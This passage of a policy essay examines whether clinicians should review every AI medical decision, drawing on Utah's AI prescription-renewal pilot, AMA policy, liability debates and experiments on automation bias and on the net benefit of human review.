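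The argument therefore mainly supports sampling, with larger samples just after launch and after each update. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the Utah pilot with meaningful safeguards. But in a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), Mello warned that once a system has won acceptance, vendors may be able to make substantial changes with less scrutiny than the original version received.

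Sampling is likely to miss rare faults. A fault that affects 10 patients in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the 0.1% sample. If the fault could be fatal, the developer should test for it before release, or a person should check every case in which it could occur.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Some of the medical bodies' concerns would remain even if the AI made no errors. Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association, which prompted the AMA's June policy, fears that replacing doctors' decisions with AI would break down the doctor-patient relationship. At the AMA's meeting, resident doctor Leanna Knight warned that underserved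 communities might get "algorithmic care" instead of a doctor's evaluation.

Doctronic's terms of service show why accountability is a concern. Under the original terms, a patient harmed by an AI renewal might have struggled to find anyone who accepted responsibility. The Utah office found that the company disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and barring the company from applying the other two terms to AI renewals.

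A doctor whom patients can reach afterwards could take that responsibility without approving every renewal. Under existing AMA policy, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), patients should be able to ask a licensed clinician for a further review when AI affects medical decisions or access to care.

Access to a doctor on request helps only when patients know that something may be wrong, so it deals better with wrong refusals than with wrong approvals. A patient whose refill the AI refuses will probably ask why, but one who receives a dangerous refill has no reason to complain until it does harm.

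Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports the licensing board, wants a licensed clinician to meaningfully review each patient's circumstances. It also wants records of what information the AI used and when clinicians overrode it. It warns that pressure to work quickly can turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and the ACP raises a similar concern about automation bias. Both groups treat this as a reason for caution about AI, but it also weakens the case for their own remedy, because if doctors tend to defer to the AI, requiring their approval protects patients less than it appears to. Neither group says how many decisions a doctor can review carefully in a day.

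The AMA's position on AI licensing is also about accountability. NewsBreak's *AMA targets downcoding, AI licensure; Jacksonville pharmacy owner indicted in $51M fraud* reported the position in November. A bill already in Congress would explore letting AI approved by the Food and Drug Administration prescribe drugs, and the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, has drafted a model state law for autonomous AI providers. Public Citizen objects that software has no professional duties. A medical board can question a doctor and punish misconduct, but withdrawing a program's licence would stop the program without holding anyone responsible.

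Experts at Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, disagree and argue that licensing clinical AI can protect patients. But refusing AI a licence does not settle whether a doctor must check every case. An unlicensed system could still renew prescriptions on behalf of a doctor or hospital that took responsibility for its decisions.

### How far the AMA has moved

In June the AMA described AI as an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", and called for physician oversight wherever AI is part of patient care. In August, Owens reported that the AMA still insisted that humans stay in the loop. On 13 October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Its central principle, Kallur reports, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".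 Authority and oversight can then change with the evidence, the risk or the technology.

Under the framework, health care providers first identify the AI's task, the patients and the setting. They examine the evidence that the AI can do the task and consider what would happen if it failed. They then decide what the AI may do and what "human or institutional oversight" it needs, and assign responsibility for the outcome. They revisit the evidence and the AI's permissions as results come in.

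A hospital might start by having a doctor approve every prescription renewal the AI proposes. If follow-up found few serious errors, the hospital might let the system renew some drugs on its own while a committee reviewed samples. It could require advance approval again after an update to the system or a cluster of errors. This resembles Utah's staged plan, so under the framework the AMA has little reason to object to the stages themselves. It can still object that Utah lacks the evidence to move from one stage to the next.

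The change is smaller than it appears, because the AMA's existing policy already allowed exceptions. It states that "with few exceptions" a qualified human should be able to intervene in medical decisions or override the AI, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher. A doctor who can override a decision doesn't necessarily have to approve it first. The June policy is also flexible enough that a treating physician could direct an AI to renew one patient's cholesterol drug for a year unless the patient reported new symptoms.

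The October framework still goes further, because it seems to let an institution's monitoring replace a doctor's review of individual cases. The AMA had already moved in this direction in August, when *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) said that the aim was "not to preserve every task physicians perform today" and that physicians should help define where human oversight remains essential.

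But the framework doesn't bind anyone, and Kallur's summary includes no maximum error rate or minimum amount of evidence. A cautious hospital and an ambitious company could both claim to follow it. The June policy still calls for the treating physician to direct these tools. The AMA has accepted in principle that oversight can decrease as evidence accumulates, but it hasn't said how much evidence would be enough.

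### Professional and commercial interests

Doctors have an interest in keeping clinical work and control over it. At the June meeting the AMA also affirmed its support for physician ownership and governance of medical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. In a survey the AMA (2026) published in March, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI. Status may matter to them as well as income. Prasad, a physician, wrote that the JAMA viewpoint on autonomous AI had made doctors angrier than anything since people began calling them "providers".

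Self-interest doesn't explain everything, however. In the same survey, 81% of physicians used AI in their work, and more than three-quarters thought it improved their ability to care for patients. The AMA has also proposed a billing framework for AI analyses that involve no physician at the point of care, which an organisation that cared only about protecting doctors' tasks would be unlikely to do. Nursing organisations oppose the framework because bedside nurses still can't bill separately for their own work, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. Public Citizen, which is not a physicians' group, reached much the same conclusion as the licensing board.

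On the other side, Doctronic gains if states allow autonomous renewals, and it also sells consultations with doctors. The licensing board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety, but gave no evidence in its letter. The state's AI office also has a stake, because it granted the exemption that made the pilot possible and then judged the remaining risks acceptable in its own memorandum.

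The ACP's request for independent, peer-reviewed studies is the most useful part of its letter, since both sides have something to gain. The ACP wants the studies to count wrongly refused refills as well as wrongly approved ones. The studies should also measure renewals by doctors, because the licensing board and the Utah office disagree about how carefully doctors now make them.

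## The case that responsibility should move from reviewers to developers and institutions

Other critics think both sides expect too much of the reviewing clinician. Whether doctors review every case or only the flagged ones, patients' safety depends on doctors noticing the software's mistakes. These critics doubt that doctors can do this reliably, and they object that doctors take the blame for the mistakes they miss. They want developers and hospitals to bear much more of the responsibility for the harm.

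### A disputed thyroid scan

*Clinician in the loop*, a May 2026 BMJ analysis by David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. The doctor sees a nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag and the nodule is a cyst, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides the flag, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

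A doctor probably faces more legal risk from wrongly dismissing a software flag than from wrongly accepting one. A patient whose biopsy comes back clear has less reason to sue than one whose doctor dismissed a flag that turned out to be cancer. A doctor might therefore accept a flag they believe is wrong, even without automation bias, and review would then fail to correct an error the reviewer had noticed.

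Agreeing with the AI can also expose a doctor to liability. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which AI finds nothing abnormal on a man's chest X-ray. A radiologist, reassured, misses a lung cancer, and the man later dies. The society, which helps doctors deal with negligence claims, warns that UK law could leave the radiologist wholly liable.

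The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this approach assumes busy clinicians can reliably correct complex software while caring for patients.

### Harms that one reviewer can't see

*Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a Lancet viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published in June, argues that human review gives more reassurance than protection. It offers three reasons. First, clinicians work under constraints, such as lack of time, that prevent them from questioning AI outputs properly. Second, AI can amplify existing inequalities in health care on an unprecedented scale. Third, some of the harm is intersectional, meaning it falls on people with a particular combination of characteristics, and a single, supposedly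 neutral reviewer may not detect it. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time might miss the harms described in the second and third reasons.

For example, a tool might miss a disease in 10% of patients overall but in 30% of older women from one ethnic group. A doctor who treats five such women with the disease in a year would see one or two misses instead of none or one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. A hospital network that treats 500 would see about 150 misses instead of 50. The network can find the problem if it records errors by patient group, but an individual doctor is unlikely to notice it, however careful they are.

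Abulibdeh and colleagues make three proposals:

- Clinicians would treat AI as one voice in their deliberations.
- Communities would own the governance of these systems and have authority to suspend harmful ones.
- Legal liability would shift from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Deliberating with an AI takes time, which the viewpoint says clinicians lack. A community body could act on a pattern like the one above, but many women would already have gone undiagnosed unless testing had revealed it before launch. The liability proposal has the most developed legal argument.

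### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Before today's medical AI, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term **moral crumple zone** for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

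*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to the law. A **liability sink** is a person who absorbs legal liability for a system's decisions, as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The paper's example from outside medicine is Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before the first impact. No driver could take over safely in that time, yet under British law the driver would probably be liable.

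The paper explains why a harmed patient in England would usually sue over the doctor's conduct. A negligence claim based on that conduct needs less evidence than a product liability claim against the developer, for which the patient needs expensive experts to identify and prove a defect in opaque software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. The doctor's employer normally pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault, so making the hospital pay does not by itself free the doctor from blame.

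Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a doctor involved. Lawton and colleagues note that developers can get a tool to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as clinical support. According to the Los Angeles Times article, US FDA guidance from January 2026 exempts software from medical device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* says that the reviewing clinician has become "a crutch for manufacturers" that want to pass risk to users. The criticism is notable because Hardian is a consultancy that advises device makers, though it also encourages them to seek approval for tools that clinicians can rely on without review.

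There is little evidence yet that courts treat doctors as liability sinks, though existing law makes it reasonable to predict that they will. The Medical Protection Society says that claims can take years to emerge, and both of its case studies are hypothetical.

Lawton and colleagues would also change the doctor's task. An AI could predict a diabetic patient's blood results and risk of heart attack under each treatment, rather than recommend insulin, and the doctor and patient would then decide together. The doctor would still be liable for the decision but would understand it better and have more control over it. This approach would suit a consultation much better than a queue of thousands of prescription renewals.

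### Whom the public blames

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, tested how people would respond to a hospital after an adverse event, an unintended injury caused by medical care rather than the patient's disease. In the first of two experiments, 299 people, nearly all of them British, learned that the event involved AI alone, a doctor alone or both. They held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone, with an average rating of 5.80, compared with 5.10 for a doctor and AI together and 4.67 for a doctor alone.

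The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways of working with AI, which Cambridge Judge Business School describes in its account of the research. In the first, AI did the main task with limited oversight. In the second, AI produced an output for the doctor to review or build on. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and used the AI's input as part of it. The average ratings, where higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of acting, were:

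| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI with limited oversight | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor's review | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor's own assessment, using AI | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

People held the hospital less responsible when the doctor made an independent assessment than when AI acted alone, by about half a standard deviation. The effect on complaints was slightly smaller, and the difference for legal action could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Having the doctor review the AI's output made no clear difference to any of the three ratings. Such a review may therefore do little to protect a hospital from public anger, while having doctors assess every case independently would save them little time.

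The participants were rating the hospital in an imaginary event, so their ratings do not show whether the public would make the doctor a moral crumple zone. The ratings also measure blame, which may have little to do with safety. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, but a hospital could do that without improving its review of AI decisions.

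*When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* describes a mock-jury study in which AI flags a possible brain bleed, the radiologist sees nothing alarming and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Jurors' views of the radiologist's liability depended strongly on how often the radiologist had reviewed the scan. Patients may want several parties to answer for an error. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of respondents would hold the hospital accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer.

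### What each liability arrangement rewards

Whoever pays for an error has a reason to prevent it, but not everyone who might pay has the means.

| Who pays | What this rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Careful checking, but also unnecessary tests and refusal to use AI | The clinician can't repair the software or reduce the caseload |
| Hospital | Careful purchasing, adequate staffing and monitoring | A small hospital may lack the experts to test AI |
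| Vendor | Better design, testing and updates | Patients may be unable to prove a defect, and the vendor can blame the way the hospital used the tool |
| Insurer or shared fund | Reliable compensation, and safer practice if premiums reflect risk | With flat premiums, careful and careless customers pay the same |

In the survey behind the AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build physicians' trust in AI. On 9 November 2026 the AMA resolved to press for laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. Under an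 earlier AMA policy, reported by Nashville Medical News, anyone who requires doctors to use AI should bear the liability for it.

The November policy would remove much of the thyroid doctor's legal risk in overriding the AI. But a law that protected every override would also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct cancer warning without looking at the scan again. The AMA's October framework for agentic AI suggests a fairer test, which assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. A doctor with the time and information to recognise an error would keep some responsibility for it.

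The European Union is making it easier to sue vendors. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats standalone AI software as a product and bars companies from limiting their liability by contract. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, courts may presume a product was defective as long as a defect is at least probable. The Medical Protection Society wants Britain to adopt similar rules. Lawton and colleagues also discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to share the risk through an insurance scheme.

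Fortune reports that Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. But Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts. This matters because liability insurance generally pays only what the insured party legally owes. If the malpractice disclaimer in Doctronic's original terms had held up in court, the policy might have paid a harmed patient little or nothing. Deleting the disclaimer, as the Utah AI office proposed, could therefore protect patients more than the policy does.

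### Preventing errors or paying for them

Liability encourages a hospital to prevent errors only if prevention costs less than the claims it avoids. Suppose an AI system seriously harms ten of a hospital's patients each year, a successful claim costs $300,000, and a $1 million monitoring programme would prevent half the harm. If every harmed patient claims and wins, the programme avoids $1.5 million in claims. If only one in five does, it avoids $300,000, and the hospital loses money by running it. Patients who do not know that an AI contributed to their care are especially unlikely to claim for harm it caused.

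The Medical Protection Society argues that making manufacturers liable has raised safety standards in medicines, aviation and medical devices, but it gives no data. Liability can also discourage useful products. A vendor that had to pay for every error might withdraw a tool that made fewer errors than the doctors it assisted.

One experiment gives some direct evidence on how responsibility affects diagnostic accuracy. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) analysed the answers of 96 licensed physicians, in four equal groups, on ten written cases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two disagreed. Those told they had full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, almost the same as the 59.2% in a control group. A group that received reminders of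 responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right.

This supports the critics' claim that putting all the responsibility on doctors does not make them better at finding errors. But doctors who were told responsibility was shared equally got only 49.6% right. That difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but their confidence was a significantly poorer guide to whether they were right. Sharing responsibility vaguely may therefore make reviewers less careful. The groups were small and nobody faced a real lawsuit. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors might come to ignore the reminders. A reminder triggered by disagreement can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, as in the chest X-ray case.

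Even a well-designed liability rule does not stop a harmful output in the moment. If an AI renews lisinopril for a patient with high potassium, a doctor, a pharmacist or a software rule still has to hold the prescription. When a person has that job, the hospital and the developer largely determine whether they can do it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary whose conditions for meaningful oversight resemble the EDPS's but also include time to assess the output. A hospital liable for not providing that time has a reason to give reviewers ten minutes for a difficult case instead of two.

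*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a division of duties that keeps the clinician involved. Developers would define the tool's intended use, document its limitations and validate updates. Health care organisations would test it locally, train staff, monitor results and respond to incidents, while clinicians would interpret its output for the individual patient. The endocrinologist would then be responsible for examining the nodule carefully, but not for a fault in software they could not inspect. Hospitals would need money and staff to carry out their duties, since The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) notes that local governance requires considerable expertise and infrastructure.

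Dividing responsibility could leave a harmed patient to work out which party was at fault. Most patients interviewed for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* mainly cared about who would help them if an AI's prediction was wrong or caused distress. To address this, the hospital could compensate the patient first and then recover the vendor's share.

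## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000, catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions. This removes 50 errors and adds 99, leaving 149, which is worse than no review. A reviewer who catches as many errors but wrongly overrides only 0.1% of the correct decisions leaves about 60. Wrong overrides matter this much because correct decisions outnumber errors by 99 to one.

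### When review removes more errors than it adds

Review reduces the number of errors when:

error rate × catch rate > share of correct outputs × wrong-override rate

The more accurate the AI, the harder this condition is to meet. The table shows the break-even point, which is the share of the AI's correct decisions that a reviewer can override before review adds more errors than it removes.

| AI's error rate | Reviewer catches 25% of errors | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 75% |
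|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 36 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 12 |
| 1% | 1 in 396 | 1 in 198 | 1 in 132 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 4,000 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 1,300 |

Emanuel's argument that doctors' corrections could do harm applies to the bottom row, where AI is nearly always right. It is much weaker for the top row, where AI makes many errors that a reviewer could catch.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Multiplying the left side by the average harm from an error the reviewer would catch, and the right side by the average harm from a wrong override, accounts for the differences. If renewing lisinopril for a patient with high potassium does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe renewal by a day, the reviewer who left 149 errors prevents harm equal to 5,000 delays and causes harm equal to 99, so the review is worthwhile. In cancer screening, a wrong override may be the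 more serious mistake, because the radiologist could be dismissing a correct warning about a tumour.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer who notices an error corrects it. This is fairly simple for a dangerous prescription, which the doctor can withhold. It is harder for a diagnosis, because the doctor can replace one wrong answer with another.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers estimate these rates by showing clinicians advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 short fictional cases. GPT-4 drafted the material, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations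 and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, although they reported less trust in the wrong ones on average.

At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because the researchers recruited through a paid online panel without verifying anyone's credentials and counted 50 missing answers as rejections. They also told participants after each case whether the AI had been right, so people soon learned that it was often wrong and may have become unusually suspicious.

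A dermatology experiment points to a similar threshold. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of a system that used the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

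The physicians clearly did better with the AI's help, but their review did not improve on the AI's own answers. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those (34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that the AI got right. Replacing the AI's answers with the physicians' final answers would therefore have raised the number of errors from 92 to 128. At these rates, the physicians' review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24% of cases, and it was wrong in 12.5%.

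Having one of these doctors consult the AI is therefore better for a patient who would otherwise see a doctor working without it but, judging by these questions, worse for one who would otherwise get the AI's answer alone. But exam-style questions contain all the facts needed to answer them, so a doctor can't do better by knowing the patient or noticing something missing from the record.

The citations made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The samples are small, but they suggest a weakness in any safeguard that relies on doctors checking the basis for an AI's recommendation, including the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a physician can review.

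Training doctors to use AI critically does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

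Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the experiment closest to everyday review, a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty message unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 doctors did not correct the mistake. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use.

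These results fit a pattern that predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions said to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment used no real AI, and clinics would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

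These findings remain relevant as models improve, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the experiments measure what clinicians do when a model makes one. The remaining mistakes might also be harder to spot. Trials published in 2026 used GPT-5 and ChatGPT-5.1, and the ChatGPT-5.1 trial again found that physicians needed help with planted errors.

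Some studies report far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's output in 0.6% of observations. Only 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. By contrast, in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and from wrong to right in 29.

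Both percentages count all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and misleads the reader in a third of those, about 0.7% of all assessments get worse. The lung pathology result is good for patients, but it may reflect an accurate AI rather than pathologists who are good at catching its errors.

### Doctors who reject good advice

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues asked 53 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. The share of responses with the right diagnosis among the top three rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 responses the doctor was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, and the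 doctors corrected only 85 of them.

Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Doctors may be less resistant to bad advice than this suggests, because the 69 seem to be all the initially correct answers, including those GPT-5 agreed with. The number of doctors GPT-5 could have misled was therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Radiologists have also been reluctant to rely on AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which they called **automation neglect**.

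The same group of people can show both automation bias and automation neglect. The dermatologists abandoned some correct answers for the AI's wrong ones and also rejected many of its correct ones. Making reviewers generally more sceptical would catch more errors but add wrong overrides, and making them more trusting would do the reverse. Either change could leave patients worse off, so reviewers need to get better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

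### Why errors get past reviewers

Reviewers miss errors partly because it is hard to watch for rare events. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes automation complacency as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. Clinicians who rarely see an error may become less vigilant over time. If an AI is wrong in 1% of renewals, a doctor who spends 1 minute 55 seconds on each, the Portuguese pace, will review for more than three hours, on average, between AI errors. If it is wrong in 0.1%, the gap is about 32 hours, or most of a working week.

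Rare errors are harder to catch, even when reviewers are not tired. In visual search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. AI errors were far more common in most of the experiments above than in a useful clinical system, so those experiments may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary practice. But reviewers who expect few errors probably also overrule fewer correct decisions, so the net effect is unclear.

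Another cause is anchoring, in which the AI's answer becomes the starting point for the reviewer's thinking. AHRQ notes that a plausible suggestion can keep clinicians from considering less obvious diagnoses. In an experiment on diagnosing autism in children, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. People anchor on human advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A second doctor who reads the first doctor's opinion may therefore be a weaker check than one who hasn't seen it.

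Time pressure probably makes reviewers worse at catching the machine's mistakes, though the evidence is not clear. In the tumour-cell experiment, it did not change how often experts switched from a right judgment to a wrong one, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, and that clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to save any.

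Omissions pose a different difficulty because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published results on how often people notice them. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4% of omissions. In another, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a careful reader could detect from the text itself, and their catch rates ranged from 42% to 92%. If a note leaves out the lisinopril patient's potassium result, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, so a reviewer has to know the test was done or look for it.

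A reviewer who would have made the same mistake as the model will not catch it, however attentive they are. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a second check is useful only to the extent that the clinician and the model fail on different cases. They give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician errs in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The model is wrong in 7.5% of cases overall, and the clinician is also wrong in a fifth of those, so even a clinician who was never swayed by the model could catch at most 80% of its errors. If the two sets of errors were independent, they would overlap in only 0.71% of cases, and the clinician could catch about 90% of the model's errors.

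Such overlap seems likely, because hard cases are often hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that the breast lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. They also cite a software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than chance would predict. Still, a person and an AI may be better at catching each other's mistakes than two AI systems are. Amoei and colleagues describe a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another.

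Review can work very well when the reviewer has independent knowledge. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition and AI note-taking in dentistry and other health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note about a patient they have just seen knows what the patient said, and the software makes mistakes often enough to keep the doctor alert. A doctor who approves a stranger's renewal from the record has neither advantage, so the result for notes is weak evidence that reviewing renewals would work as well.

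### What averages across studies hide

The best-known attempt to settle whether people improve AI's decisions is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Emanuel and his co-authors cite. Its overall average combines gains in tasks where people were more accurate than AI with losses in tasks where AI was more accurate. The net-benefit condition may explain this pattern, because the more accurate an AI is, the fewer errors people can correct and the more correct answers they can spoil. A hospital therefore cannot use the average to decide whether to review a particular tool's decisions.

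Clinical trials have often found that AI alone does better than clinicians working with it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of the trial, access raised scores by 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than both the physicians with access and those without it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled later trials and found more mixed results. Clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. Working with AI improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

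A broader review gives a more favourable impression, partly because the studies it covers usually compared people using AI with people working alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and classed the findings of 86% as positive, which could mean better accuracy, faster work or greater acceptance by staff. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made the comparison with people working alone, only 36 also reported how the AI performed by itself, so the other 31 cannot show whether the clinician improved the AI's decisions.

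The review also found little evidence on whether clinicians trusted AI at the right times. Only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust, usually by asking people about it, and six of those compared that trust with how trustworthy the AI was. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for this comparison, since Choudhury and colleagues found that people accept advice they say they distrust. Of 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four judged effectiveness by patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths.

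Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) also describe mixed results, often with unclear causes, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Together, these reviews suggest that AI usually helps clinicians, but that clinicians improve AI's results only under certain conditions. Supporters of universal review therefore can't cite the benefits of AI to clinicians as evidence that clinicians improve AI's results.

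### Ways to improve review

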